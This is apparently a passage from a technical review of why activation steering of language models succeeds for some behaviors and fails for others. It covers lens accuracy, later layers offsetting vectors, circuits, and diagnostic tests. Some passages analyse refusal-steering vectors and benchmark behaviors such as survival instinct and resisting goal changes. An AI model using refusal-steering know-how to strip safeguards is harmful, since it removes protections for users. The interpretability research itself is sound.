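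Lens accuracy may predict steering partly because it reflects responsiveness, which depends on how probable the target word already is. Adding 2 to a target word's logit raises a probability of 30% to 76%, but a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. If a model would hardly ever end a template with "ancient" or "modern", lens accuracy will be near zero and steering will raise the probability of those words only slightly, whatever the vector's direction.

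Two of Billa's results fit this explanation. He measured alignment directly by passing each vector through the unembedding and recording the weight on the target word. In three models, this measure predicted the steering effect less well (0.73 to 0.84) than lens accuracy did (0.86 to 0.90), although it is closer to the mechanism he proposes. Lens accuracy in Gemma also predicted steering in Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.88, almost as high as the 0.91 for Llama's own lens accuracy. This would make sense if the results depended largely on which words suit the templates. Measuring the change in the target's logit relative to the other answer would distinguish the two explanations.

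Lens accuracy can also be high when the lens does not distinguish the two answers. In a family with two equally common answers, a lens that gives the same answer every time is correct on half the prompts. Lens accuracy did not exceed 0.495 in any controlled family in Gemma.

This could explain parity, one of the two exceptions Billa discusses. The lens accuracy for parity was 0.27, but steering towards "odd" raised the word's probability by less than 0.01. If the lens often gave "even" regardless of the number, its accuracy would be well above zero even if the activations for odd and even numbers barely differed. The parity vector was indeed short. Its length was 14, compared with 112 for the vector that separates Europe from Asia. It also gave more than 13,000 other tokens a higher weight than "odd".

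Gender, the other apparent exception, may not be one. In his discussion, Billa reports a lens accuracy of 0.50 and a rise of only 0.012 for "she". He attributes the small rise to the word's initial probability of about 0.4. But his full list of families gives a rise of 0.151, the third largest in Gemma. Even if 0.012 is correct, the initial probability doesn't explain it, because responsiveness at a probability of 0.4 is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} = 0.49$, almost the maximum of 0.5.

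### Nonlinear encoding or a missing computation

Billa concludes that the concepts in the middle layers are present but nonlinearly encoded. His evidence comes from a small neural network trained to correct the activation before the unembedding. On sequences, the network exceeded 90% accuracy at layer 5, while lens accuracy stayed at zero until layer 18. But the lens is untrained, and a trained linear correction might have done as well as the network.

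His own linear probe results point towards that possibility. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer in all five families, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Taken at face value, these results mean that the concepts are represented linearly but their directions do not point towards the right output tokens.

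However, the 93% accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. If the probe separated the same two groups as the steering vector, the groups were very unequal. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so always guessing "not the target" would be right 98% of the time, and 88 to 99% of the time in the other families. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two groups, would show whether the probe could tell them apart.

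The network's success is also hard to interpret. It answered every geography prompt correctly, while Gemma answered only 60% correctly, so the network must have learned some of the answers in training. At layer 5, it may be reading "Wednesday" from the end of a list and supplying "Thursday" itself. In that case, the middle layers would hold the information needed to compute the answer, but Gemma would not compute it until later, so even a better steering method would find no answer in those layers.

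Billa also tried the tuned lens, training a linear correction for each layer on general text. At layer 22, it raised accuracy on geography from 0.26 to 0.70. In general, concepts became readable two to five layers earlier, but still much later than with the network. A linear correction therefore removes some of the gap. To find out how much, one could train a linear map on the same prompts as the network and test both on items left out of training.

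### Behaviors that steer from the middle layers

Billa's answers are single tokens, so steering in the last few layers is close to raising the answer's logit directly. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a vector, trained to improve mathematical reasoning, that worked this way at the second-to-last layer of a Qwen model. It acted on the unembedding and through the last layer's MLP (the feed-forward network that follows the attention heads), largely bypassing attention.

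Personality and refusal vectors usually work much earlier. Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2 at layer 13 of 32, a depth where lens accuracy was zero in the four transformer models Billa compared. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that the best refusal vector for Gemma 2 2B came from layer 15. At that layer, all five of Billa's factual families had zero lens accuracy.

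The logit lens may miss vectors that work. When Cheng and colleagues applied it to their difference-of-means refusal vector for Llama 3.2 3B, which does steer the model, the top tokens had no clear connection to refusal. They then multiplied the vector by the matrices that determine what each attention head writes to the residual stream. For the most important heads, the top tokens concerned refusal and harm. Later layers can evidently convert a vector into output-aligned directions.

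In Billa's own refusal experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the steering effect across layers had a correlation of 0.945 with the separability of harmful and benign prompts. He used separability as the predictor here instead of lens accuracy. Separability is close to what his probe measured, and he argues that probe accuracy is uninformative.

Evidence from sparse autoencoders does support output alignment. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) compares features whose top lens tokens match the text they produce with features whose top lens tokens match the text that activates them. The first group steers significantly better. Part of this advantage comes from how the groups are defined, since measuring what a feature produces already requires intervening on it.

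Lens accuracy looks useful for choosing a layer when the target is a particular word. It has not been shown to explain why some personality datasets steer badly. Tan and colleagues' worst datasets did not improve at later layers, contrary to the simplest prediction.

### When later layers offset the change

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was, and trained probes to predict the ratings from the activations. Adding the probe direction for happiness at one layer did not change the model's ratings. The probes detected the added direction at first, but the signal disappeared within a few layers. Steering along the probe directions across a span of seven or eight layers affected the output, as did adding a difference-of-means vector at a single layer. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers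 corrected the single-layer probe intervention.

Another explanation is that the probes at later layers read different directions. Even if no layer subtracted the added vector, the readings could fade because the later probes were looking elsewhere. The success of the difference-of-means vector fits this explanation too, as the example with two numbers shows. To distinguish the explanations, one can run the steered and unsteered models on the same text and compute how much of the vector remains:

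$$R_\ell = \frac{(\tilde h_\ell - h_\ell) \cdot s}{\lambda\,\|s\|^2}$$

Here $\tilde h_\ell$ and $h_\ell$ are the steered and unsteered activations at layer $\ell$. $R_\ell$ is 1 right after steering and falls towards 0 if later layers subtract the vector. A second test holds the outputs of later components at their unsteered values. If the steering effect grows, those components were offsetting it, and if it shrinks, they were helping to produce it. Cheng and colleagues found an attention head in Gemma that counteracted the refusal vector, though the vector still worked well overall.

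*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) measures where blocks of layers bring nearby activations closer together and where they spread them apart. Real activations lie in regions of compression, called basins, which are separated by zones of expansion. English and Chinese text occupy separate basins in Llama 3.1 8B, as do refusals and compliant answers in Llama 3 8B. On this geometric account, a push that keeps an activation within its basin will mostly fade, while one that moves it into another basin will change the output.

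Finlayson and colleagues tested this by choosing the steering strength for each token so that it landed in the Chinese basin. On web text, the model's top prediction was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the figures were 69.1% and 68.1%. These gains are small, so a well-tuned fixed strength captures most of the benefit. If basins explain an unsteerable behavior, its response to increasing steering strength should show the same plateaus as the weekdays, and a sweep that stops at too low a strength would miss the jump.

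Later layers may oppose a change without any mechanism for detecting errors. When researchers remove a component from a model, other components often seem to compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the unmodified model. Strong opposition could therefore make some behaviors harder to steer, but nobody seems to have compared its strength between behaviors that are easy to steer and those that are hard to steer.

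Steered models can also recover partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), some models corrected themselves and returned to the topic while the steering vector was still active. Explicit corrections were most common in the largest model tested. In such cases, a measure based on the first token would show more steering than a judge would find in the whole answer.

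### Many components

If many components each contribute a little to a behavior, a vector that reaches only some of them may have a weak effect. Circuit studies can show how many components a vector acts through. Cheng and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output that carries the effect of a refusal vector. They steered the model while resetting every connection outside the set to its unsteered value. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%.

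The vector mostly changed what attention heads copy, rather than which tokens they attend to. Fixing every head's attention pattern to what it was without steering reduced steering success by 9% on average across three models, while fixing the values that the heads copy reduced it by 64%. Removing the vector from the direct input to the MLPs reduced it by 45%.

Even 10% of the connections amounts to 900 in Gemma 2 2B and 16,100 in Qwen 3 8B. Refusal is among the easiest behaviors to steer, so having many contributing components does not by itself prevent steering. A single vector in the residual stream can affect all of them.

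The study is also relevant to Braun's finding that nearly perpendicular vectors can steer equally well. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors from three training methods. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and each vector worked through the others' circuits. A vector also kept most of its effect after the researchers set 85 to 96% of its entries to zero. These results support the idea that such vectors share a small effective part and differ mainly in the rest.

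Fan and colleagues studied how the effects of steering spread through the layers for the 150 concepts in ASTEER. Their classifier, SteerBoost, compares steered and unsteered activations on the same first few tokens of an answer, at up to 15 layers after the steered one. It uses features such as how far the activation has moved and whether the movement still follows the steering vector to predict whether the full answer will be under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered.

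On concepts absent from its training data, SteerBoost had a macro-F1 score of about 0.72 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.65 to 0.69 for probe vectors (macro-F1 averages performance over the three outcomes, and 1 is perfect). It recognized over-steering best, with 87 to 93% of cases correct. It had the most trouble telling success from under-steering, the distinction that matters most for explaining weak steering, and mistook 20 to 37% of successes for under-steering. When used to choose which strengths to try, it found a working strength almost as often as an exhaustive search, with about 11% of the generated tokens.

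The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the features' importance, so much of the outcome can be predicted from them. The direction of the movement mattered more than its size. Importance was spread fairly evenly over the layers, but this doesn't show that many layers compute the behavior, because the same signal appears at every later layer and a classifier can rely partly on each copy.

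The most direct comparison of steering few and many components comes from *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026), which studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each of the model's 48 layers, a router scores 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to the top eight. Instead of adding a vector to the residual stream, Athmaram and colleagues found the expert in each layer to which the router most often sent words for a concept, and raised that expert's score.

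Steering the whole band of middle layers towards religion or money raised the probability of matching words to 17 to 28 times the level with random experts. Steering only the few experts shared by a concept's Chinese and English words raised it to 2 to 4 times that level. For religion, steering two middle blocks of eight layers separately multiplied the probability by 3.5 and 8.4. If the blocks contributed independently, steering both would multiply it by about 29, close to the top of the range for the whole band. The layers' separate effects may therefore explain the result, without the layers needing to change together. Steering more layers also applies a larger total push, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of components.

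Steering many layers did not make the hard concepts steerable either. Of nine concepts steered in the same way, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and the other six, including medicine, food and travel, did not respond reliably. Neither the distinctiveness nor the frequency of a concept's words explained why some concepts responded more than others.

Even the successful concepts rarely affected the text. The probability of religious words rose from 0.1% to 0.8%, and steering towards money did not increase the share of money words. But steering a colon in computer code along the path of a colon in a clock time raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%. Steering just the first four tokens raised it to 60%, which suggests that writing one digit makes further digits more likely. Athmaram and colleagues also removed single experts to test whether the model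 depended on them, but the results were inconclusive, perhaps because other experts compensated.

No study seems to have compared how many components contribute to behaviors that steer easily and to those that don't. Cheng and colleagues' method would need to be changed for this comparison, because it measures each circuit as a fraction of the total steering effect, which means dividing by a number near zero when a behavior hardly steers. A comparison could instead trace the components that distinguish positive from negative examples in the unsteered model. It should cover several behaviors from each end of Tan and colleagues' ranking and use the same question format and threshold for counting a component throughout.

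The next step would be to steer each behavior at one layer and then at several, using difference-of-means vectors from each layer and keeping the total change to the residual stream, relative to its usual size, the same in both cases. If the number of components affects how well a behavior can be steered, the behaviors that are hard to steer should depend on more components and improve more with the extra layers than the easy ones.

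## Telling the explanations apart when they predict the same measurements

A mix of behaviors, a curved concept and harmless variation between pairs each lower directional agreement, so low agreement in a dataset that steers badly doesn't reveal the cause. Artificial datasets, where the cause is known, show how serious this problem is.

### Three datasets with an agreement of 0.5

Suppose that every pair difference $\delta_i$ has length 1, and that the differences follow one of three patterns:

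- **Mixture:** they point in four directions at right angles to one another, with a quarter of the pairs in each.
- **Noise:** each is the sum of one shared direction and a component at right angles to it that is 1.73 times as long and points somewhere different for every pair.
- **Arc:** they spread evenly over an arc that reaches an angle $a$ on either side of its center.

The agreement is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ for the mixture and $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.73^2} = 0.5$ for the noise. For the arc, it is the average cosine over the angles from $-a$ to $a$:

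$$c = \frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac{\sin a}{a}$$

This equals 0.5 when $a$ is 108.6 degrees. All three steering vectors have length 0.5, so rescaling them would not separate the datasets. The signal-to-noise ratio would not separate them either. If each pair's positive and negative examples lie symmetrically around a common point, the ratio is $2c^2/(1-c^2)$, or 0.67 in every case.

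The effect of steering depends on which direction changes each input's answer. Call this direction $r_i$, and define the dose as the vector's effect divided by the effect of the input's own difference:

$$\mathrm{dose}_i = \frac{r_i \cdot s}{r_i \cdot \delta_i}$$

In the mixture, each input responds along the direction of its own sub-behavior. In the noise dataset, every input responds along the shared direction, and the noise doesn't affect answers. In the arc, each input responds along its own difference, at an angle $\theta$ from the steering vector, so the input receives a dose of $0.5\cos\theta$.

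| Dataset | Average dose | Range of doses | Anti-steerable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.25 | 0.25 for every input | 0% |
| Noise | 1 | About 1 for every input | 0% |
| Arc | 0.25 | −0.16 to 0.5 | 17% |

Steering works in the noise dataset because averaging over 250 pairs removes most of the noise, leaving a vector that has a cosine of 0.994 with the shared direction. In the mixture, steering is weak but always moves inputs in the right direction, and quadrupling its strength would produce the full effect on every input. In the arc, the same increase would move the 17% of inputs that are more than 90 degrees from the steering vector further in the wrong direction.

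The mixture and the arc have the same average dose for a general reason. Whenever inputs respond along their own differences, and these have equal length $L$, the average dose is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i \cdot s}{L^2} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{L^2} = c^2$$

Agreement then determines the average effect regardless of the pattern of the differences, so a correlation between agreement and steerability can't identify the pattern. The noise dataset is an exception only because its noise doesn't affect answers. If it did, every input would get a dose of 0.25, as in the mixture. We can't tell from the training activations whether noise affects answers.

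### Perfect agreement without any effect

In a fourth dataset, all the differences point in the same direction, so agreement is 1, but the later layers don't use that direction, so steering has no effect at any strength. Adding the same noise as before would lower agreement to 0.5, and steering would still have no effect. An agreement of 0.5 can therefore occur with full doses, quarter doses, some reversed doses or no effect.

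In real results too, a geometric measure can fail to match the steering outcome. *Sweep Less, Steer More* compares the discriminability index $d'$ with steering on five multiple-choice behaviors. Hallucination had a high $d'$ and survival instinct a low one, but in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ raised the share of matching answers from 46% to 78% for survival instinct and only from 36% to 48% for hallucination. These figures are rough because there were only 50 test questions per behavior, but the difference between the gains is large.

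### What clustering and separability add

Clustering separates the three patterns. The table shows agreement within clusters on held-out pairs for different numbers of clusters.

| Clusters | Mixture | Noise | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | About 0.7 | About 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.00 | About 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 1.00 | About 0.5 | 0.99 |

K-means cuts an evenly filled arc into equal segments and makes nearly the same cuts in any two halves of the data, so clusters that reappear in held-out data aren't enough to show that a dataset mixes separate behaviors. Better steering with one vector per cluster isn't enough either. With just two vectors, the arc would have no anti-steerable inputs, because every input would be within 54 degrees of its own cluster's vector. Unlike the arc, the mixture has gaps between its clusters, and its agreement stops rising at four clusters.

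Separability helps distinguish the arc from the mixture and the noise dataset. In those two, every difference has the same component along the steering vector, so the positive and negative examples don't overlap along it. In the arc, $d'$ is only 2.4 and the best possible classifier gets 17% of examples wrong. But this result depends on where the examples lie. If all the negative examples sat at the center of the circle and the positive ones on the arc, only a nonlinear classifier could separate them perfectly.

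A more direct measure of curvature can give the same result for a curve and for noise in many dimensions. *PersonaManifold* (2026) divides the distance between two personas along the data's surface by the straight-line distance, and recommends the ratio as an indicator of when curved steering will help. The ratio is 2 between the two ends of the arc. It can also be about 2 in the noise dataset if the surface distance is measured by hopping between neighboring data points. All the points in that dataset are about equally far apart, so a route through one intermediate point is about twice as long as the direct one.

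### Predictions for five measurements

Five measurements together distinguish most of the explanations: agreement, the anti-steerable share, cluster behavior on held-out pairs, linear classifier accuracy on held-out pairs, and output alignment. A dagger marks predictions that need a further assumption.

| Explanation | Agreement | Anti-steerable share | Clusters | Linear separability | Output alignment |
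|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless noise (steering should work) | Low | Low | None | High | High† |
| Surface feature | High† | About half† | None† | High, but lower on balanced examples | Points at the feature's tokens† |
| Mixture of unrelated behaviors | Low | Low | A fixed number | High† | High for each cluster's vector† |
| Mixture of opposed behaviors | Low | The smaller behavior's share | A fixed number | Low† | High for each cluster's vector† |
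| Curve | Low† | Moderate† | No natural number | Lower than nonlinear separability† | Changes along the curve† |
| Direction that later layers don't use | Any | About half, with tiny slopes | None | High | Low |
| Many components | Any† | Low, with small slopes† | None | High† | Low at any one layer† |

Many of the daggers concern how the examples were written. The predictions in the surface-feature row are for the case where the feature accompanies the behavior in every training pair but not in the test questions. If the feature is the answer letter and the experimenter balances the letters in training, agreement falls and the letter produces two clusters. Removing the letter's direction makes the clusters disappear.

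The values in the curve row depend on how much of the curve the data covers. If the arc reaches 30 degrees either side of its center, agreement is 0.95 and steering moves every input the right way. Anti-steerable inputs appear only when the arc extends more than 90 degrees either side, where agreement is below 0.64. For a direction that changes with context, one of the mixture rows applies if there are a few distinct contexts, and the curve row applies if the contexts change gradually.

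The many-components row has so many daggers because that explanation implies little about geometry. One vector can affect many components, as it does with refusal, so the explanation predicts weak steering only if a vector applied at one layer does not affect most of them.

Output alignment is the hardest of the five to measure for personality datasets. *Sweep Less, Steer More* points out that lens accuracy requires one known correct token, which sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility don't have. A substitute is to measure how much the vector changes the answer logits per unit of its length, and compare that with the change from other vectors of the same length. This is almost the same as measuring steerability, so it can help locate a failure but can't predict one.

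Even several measurements may not explain every failure. For three of his families of factual prompts, Billa clustered the prompts on which steering failed to produce the target word, using five measurements at the layer with the highest lens accuracy. In 30 to 90% of the failures, depending on the family, the activation pointed away from the target along the steering direction. In another 10 to 27%, the activation lay far from the average, and later layers greatly amplified small random changes. But 10 to 35% of the failures looked the same as successes on all five measurements. Billa suggests looking at the whole output distribution for these, since the correct word often ranked second to fifth.

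### The order of tests for one behavior

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, and to remove causes that would distort later tests. For example, testing for the effect of the answer letter comes before testing for clustering, because letters can create clusters.

1. **Sweep the layer and strength, and compare with random vectors of the same length.** If some setting works on new questions, the original settings were at fault. If the real vector never does better than a random one, the likely causes are a direction that later layers don't use, a nearly even mix of opposed behaviors, or too few pairs.
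2. **Ask every question with the options in both orders.** If most of the anti-steerable inputs disappear once the two slopes are averaged, the letter explains them. If they remain, the letter is not the main cause, though other surface features could be.
3. **Compute the vector separately from two halves of the pairs.** With 125 pairs in each half, the two vectors should have a cosine of about 0.98 if agreement is 0.5, and 0.89 if it is 0.25. Values like these rule out a shortage of pairs. A value near zero means that the pairs share almost no direction, or that opposed behaviors cancel out.
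4. **Cluster the differences on one half and test the clusters on the other.** If agreement levels off at a small number of clusters and each cluster's vector works best on its own inputs, the dataset is probably mixed. If agreement keeps rising, a curve or a gradually changing direction is more likely. If it never rises, neither a simple mixture nor a simple curve explains the low agreement.
5. **Train a linear and a nonlinear classifier, and test both on held-out pairs.** If the linear one does well, the problem lies in the choice of vector or in the later layers. If only the nonlinear one does well, no single direction is enough. If both fail, the layer may not contain the behavior at all, or the examples may be mislabeled.
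6. **Test whether later layers use the direction.** If the examples are easy to separate but steering has no more effect than a random vector, the remaining candidates are an unused direction and a behavior computed later. Steering at later layers, and then at several layers with the same total push, helps to tell these apart from a behavior spread over many components.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* shortens the sweep in step 1 by searching only the three layers with the highest $d'$. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, this took 15 runs per behavior, compared with 110 for a full search of 22 layers at five strengths. On multiple-choice questions, the shorter search recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the best layer. On open-ended answers, it recovered 90 to 100%, depending on which tokens the vectors came from. The comparison doesn't include three randomly chosen layers,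 which might also do well if many layers work. The shortcut is also riskier for hard behaviors. For survival instinct in Llama, the best open-ended score with vectors averaged over whole responses was 0.76, but the top three layers reached only 0.50.

The sweep should record the whole curve of effect against strength, because a result at one strength can be misleading. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares steering in ordinary chat with steering in tool-using agents by taking the ratio of the two effects. In all five cases where Pinto could score the ratio, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.07 to 1.11. Two cases had almost the same ratio at selected strengths, 1.00 and 1.04, although the agent needed more strength than the chat model in one and less in the other. Similarly, two behaviors that steer poorly could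 show the same effect at strength 1, one because it needs stronger steering and the other because steering has the opposite effect on some inputs.

For step 6, a useful experiment is to add the vector at its usual layer and subtract it at a later one. If the effect survives, some layer in between has already used the vector and written the result elsewhere in the residual stream. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes this test for function vectors on four word tasks in two models. The effect survived only when the vector was subtracted late, at depths where unrelated comparison vectors also began to change the answer. For these tasks, the vector apparently had to remain in the stream for many layers, so anything that cancelled it along the way would have made steering fail.

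The same work also shows why random vectors are not a sufficient control. In Qwen, the target vector had a normalized effect of 0.54, a random vector 0.18, and three structured comparison vectors 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random vector as a control, the target vector would have looked specific. In Llama, by contrast, the target vector had an effect of 0.82 and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. Vectors for other behaviors, rescaled to the same length, are therefore a better control than random vectors alone.

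### Changing a cause on purpose

These tests can narrow down the cause for one behavior, but they are mostly observational. Stronger evidence comes from introducing a suspected cause and checking whether steering gets worse in the predicted way. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on six multiple-choice behaviors that steer well, including myopic reward and power-seeking, and corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs. They replaced pairs with random strings of characters, swapped the positive and negative labels, or substituted pairs from another behavior. They kept the test questions and steering strength the same.

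Averaging gives a prediction for each kind of corruption. The table assumes that 30% of the pairs are corrupted, that all differences have the same average effect on the vector's length, and that random pairs cancel out. The other behavior's vector has a cosine of −0.67 with the original one, the same as between the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and resisting changes to one's goals.

| Corruption | Push along the original vector | Cosine with the original vector |
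|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.7 | 1 |
| Swapped labels | 0.4 | 1 |
| Opposed behavior | 0.5 | 0.91 |

The results mostly follow this pattern. Random strings shortened the vector without changing its direction, and hardly affected steering. Swapped labels also left the direction nearly unchanged but shortened the vector much more, and steering got worse once swapped pairs made up more than about 20% of the data. Anderson and colleagues note that retuning the steering strength would almost completely fix this. Pairs from an opposed behavior changed the vector's direction, weakened the intended effect and usually pushed the model towards the opposed behavior. Pairs from a similar behavior did less damage and sometimes even improved steering.

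The random strings test whether disagreement between pairs itself harms steering. If a dataset starts with an agreement of 0.5 and random differences replace 40% of its pairs, agreement should fall to about 0.3. That drop spans most of the gap between Braun's best and worst datasets, yet steering changed little, so disagreement from irrelevant variation can't explain his worst results. The results with opposed behaviors show that mixing behaviors can do real harm, but only in substantial proportions, since most kinds of corruption did little damage up to 10 or 20% of the pairs.

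These experiments corrupted only the training pairs, whereas a naturally mixed dataset has mixed test questions too. All six behaviors also steered well to begin with, so the experiments show what could make a behavior hard to steer, but not whether this is why other behaviors are hard to steer.

### A study that would compare the explanations

No study from 2026 seems to have tested all the explanations on the same behaviors. Bhattarai and Alhanai came closest among observational studies, testing four measures on 38 datasets in six models. But they correlated each measure with steerability separately, so two measures could appear to explain the same differences between datasets. Billa's experiments include output alignment, but only for single-word answers. *Curveball Steering* varies curvature directly, but in artificial data. Anderson and colleagues manipulated the training pairs of real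 models but included no behaviors that are hard to steer.

A joint study would compute all five measurements for the same behaviors and models, and enter them together in one regression. The outcomes would be the average slope and the anti-steerable share. The study would rescale all vectors to a common length and ask every question with its answer options in both orders. It would also use a smaller set of open-ended prompts to check whether the results extend beyond multiple choice. Each behavior would need two datasets by different writers, to separate behaviors that are hard to steer from badly written questions.

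Telling the explanations apart depends more on the number of behaviors than on the number of questions or layers. With 40 behaviors and five measurements, a measurement's correlation with steerability, after controlling for the other four, would have to be about 0.33 to differ reliably from zero. With 120 behaviors, 0.18 would be enough. Adding models helps less than adding behaviors, because models rank behaviors similarly. Leaving out near-duplicate measurements is also important. If two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty about each one's separate contribution is 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. Agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio would probably have this problem.

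The study would then manipulate the causes in behaviors that steer well:

- Mix in a second behavior, in both the training pairs and the test questions. The anti-steerable share should rise with the share of the second behavior if the two are opposed, and stay low if they are unrelated.
- Add random variation to the training pairs alone. Agreement should fall, but steering should hardly change after rescaling.
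- Turn the vector towards a direction that later layers barely respond to, keeping its length the same. The slope should shrink in proportion to the useful part that remains, without many inputs reversing.

Curvature is harder to manipulate, since researchers can't change the shape of a concept's representation inside an existing model. They could train small models on artificial tasks in which a concept is represented as either a line or a circle, with the same number of examples and the same distance between neighboring values. Steering both kinds of representation with difference-of-means vectors would show how much curvature alone impairs steering.

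The last part would do the reverse and try to repair the hard behaviors by sorting mixed questions, choosing a vector for each input, or steering at a layer where the direction has an effect. The researchers would first use the five measurements to predict which behaviors each repair should help. An explanation would gain support if its repair worked on those behaviors and did little for the rest. If every repair helped every behavior about equally, the measurements would not identify the causes, even if they predicted steerability well.
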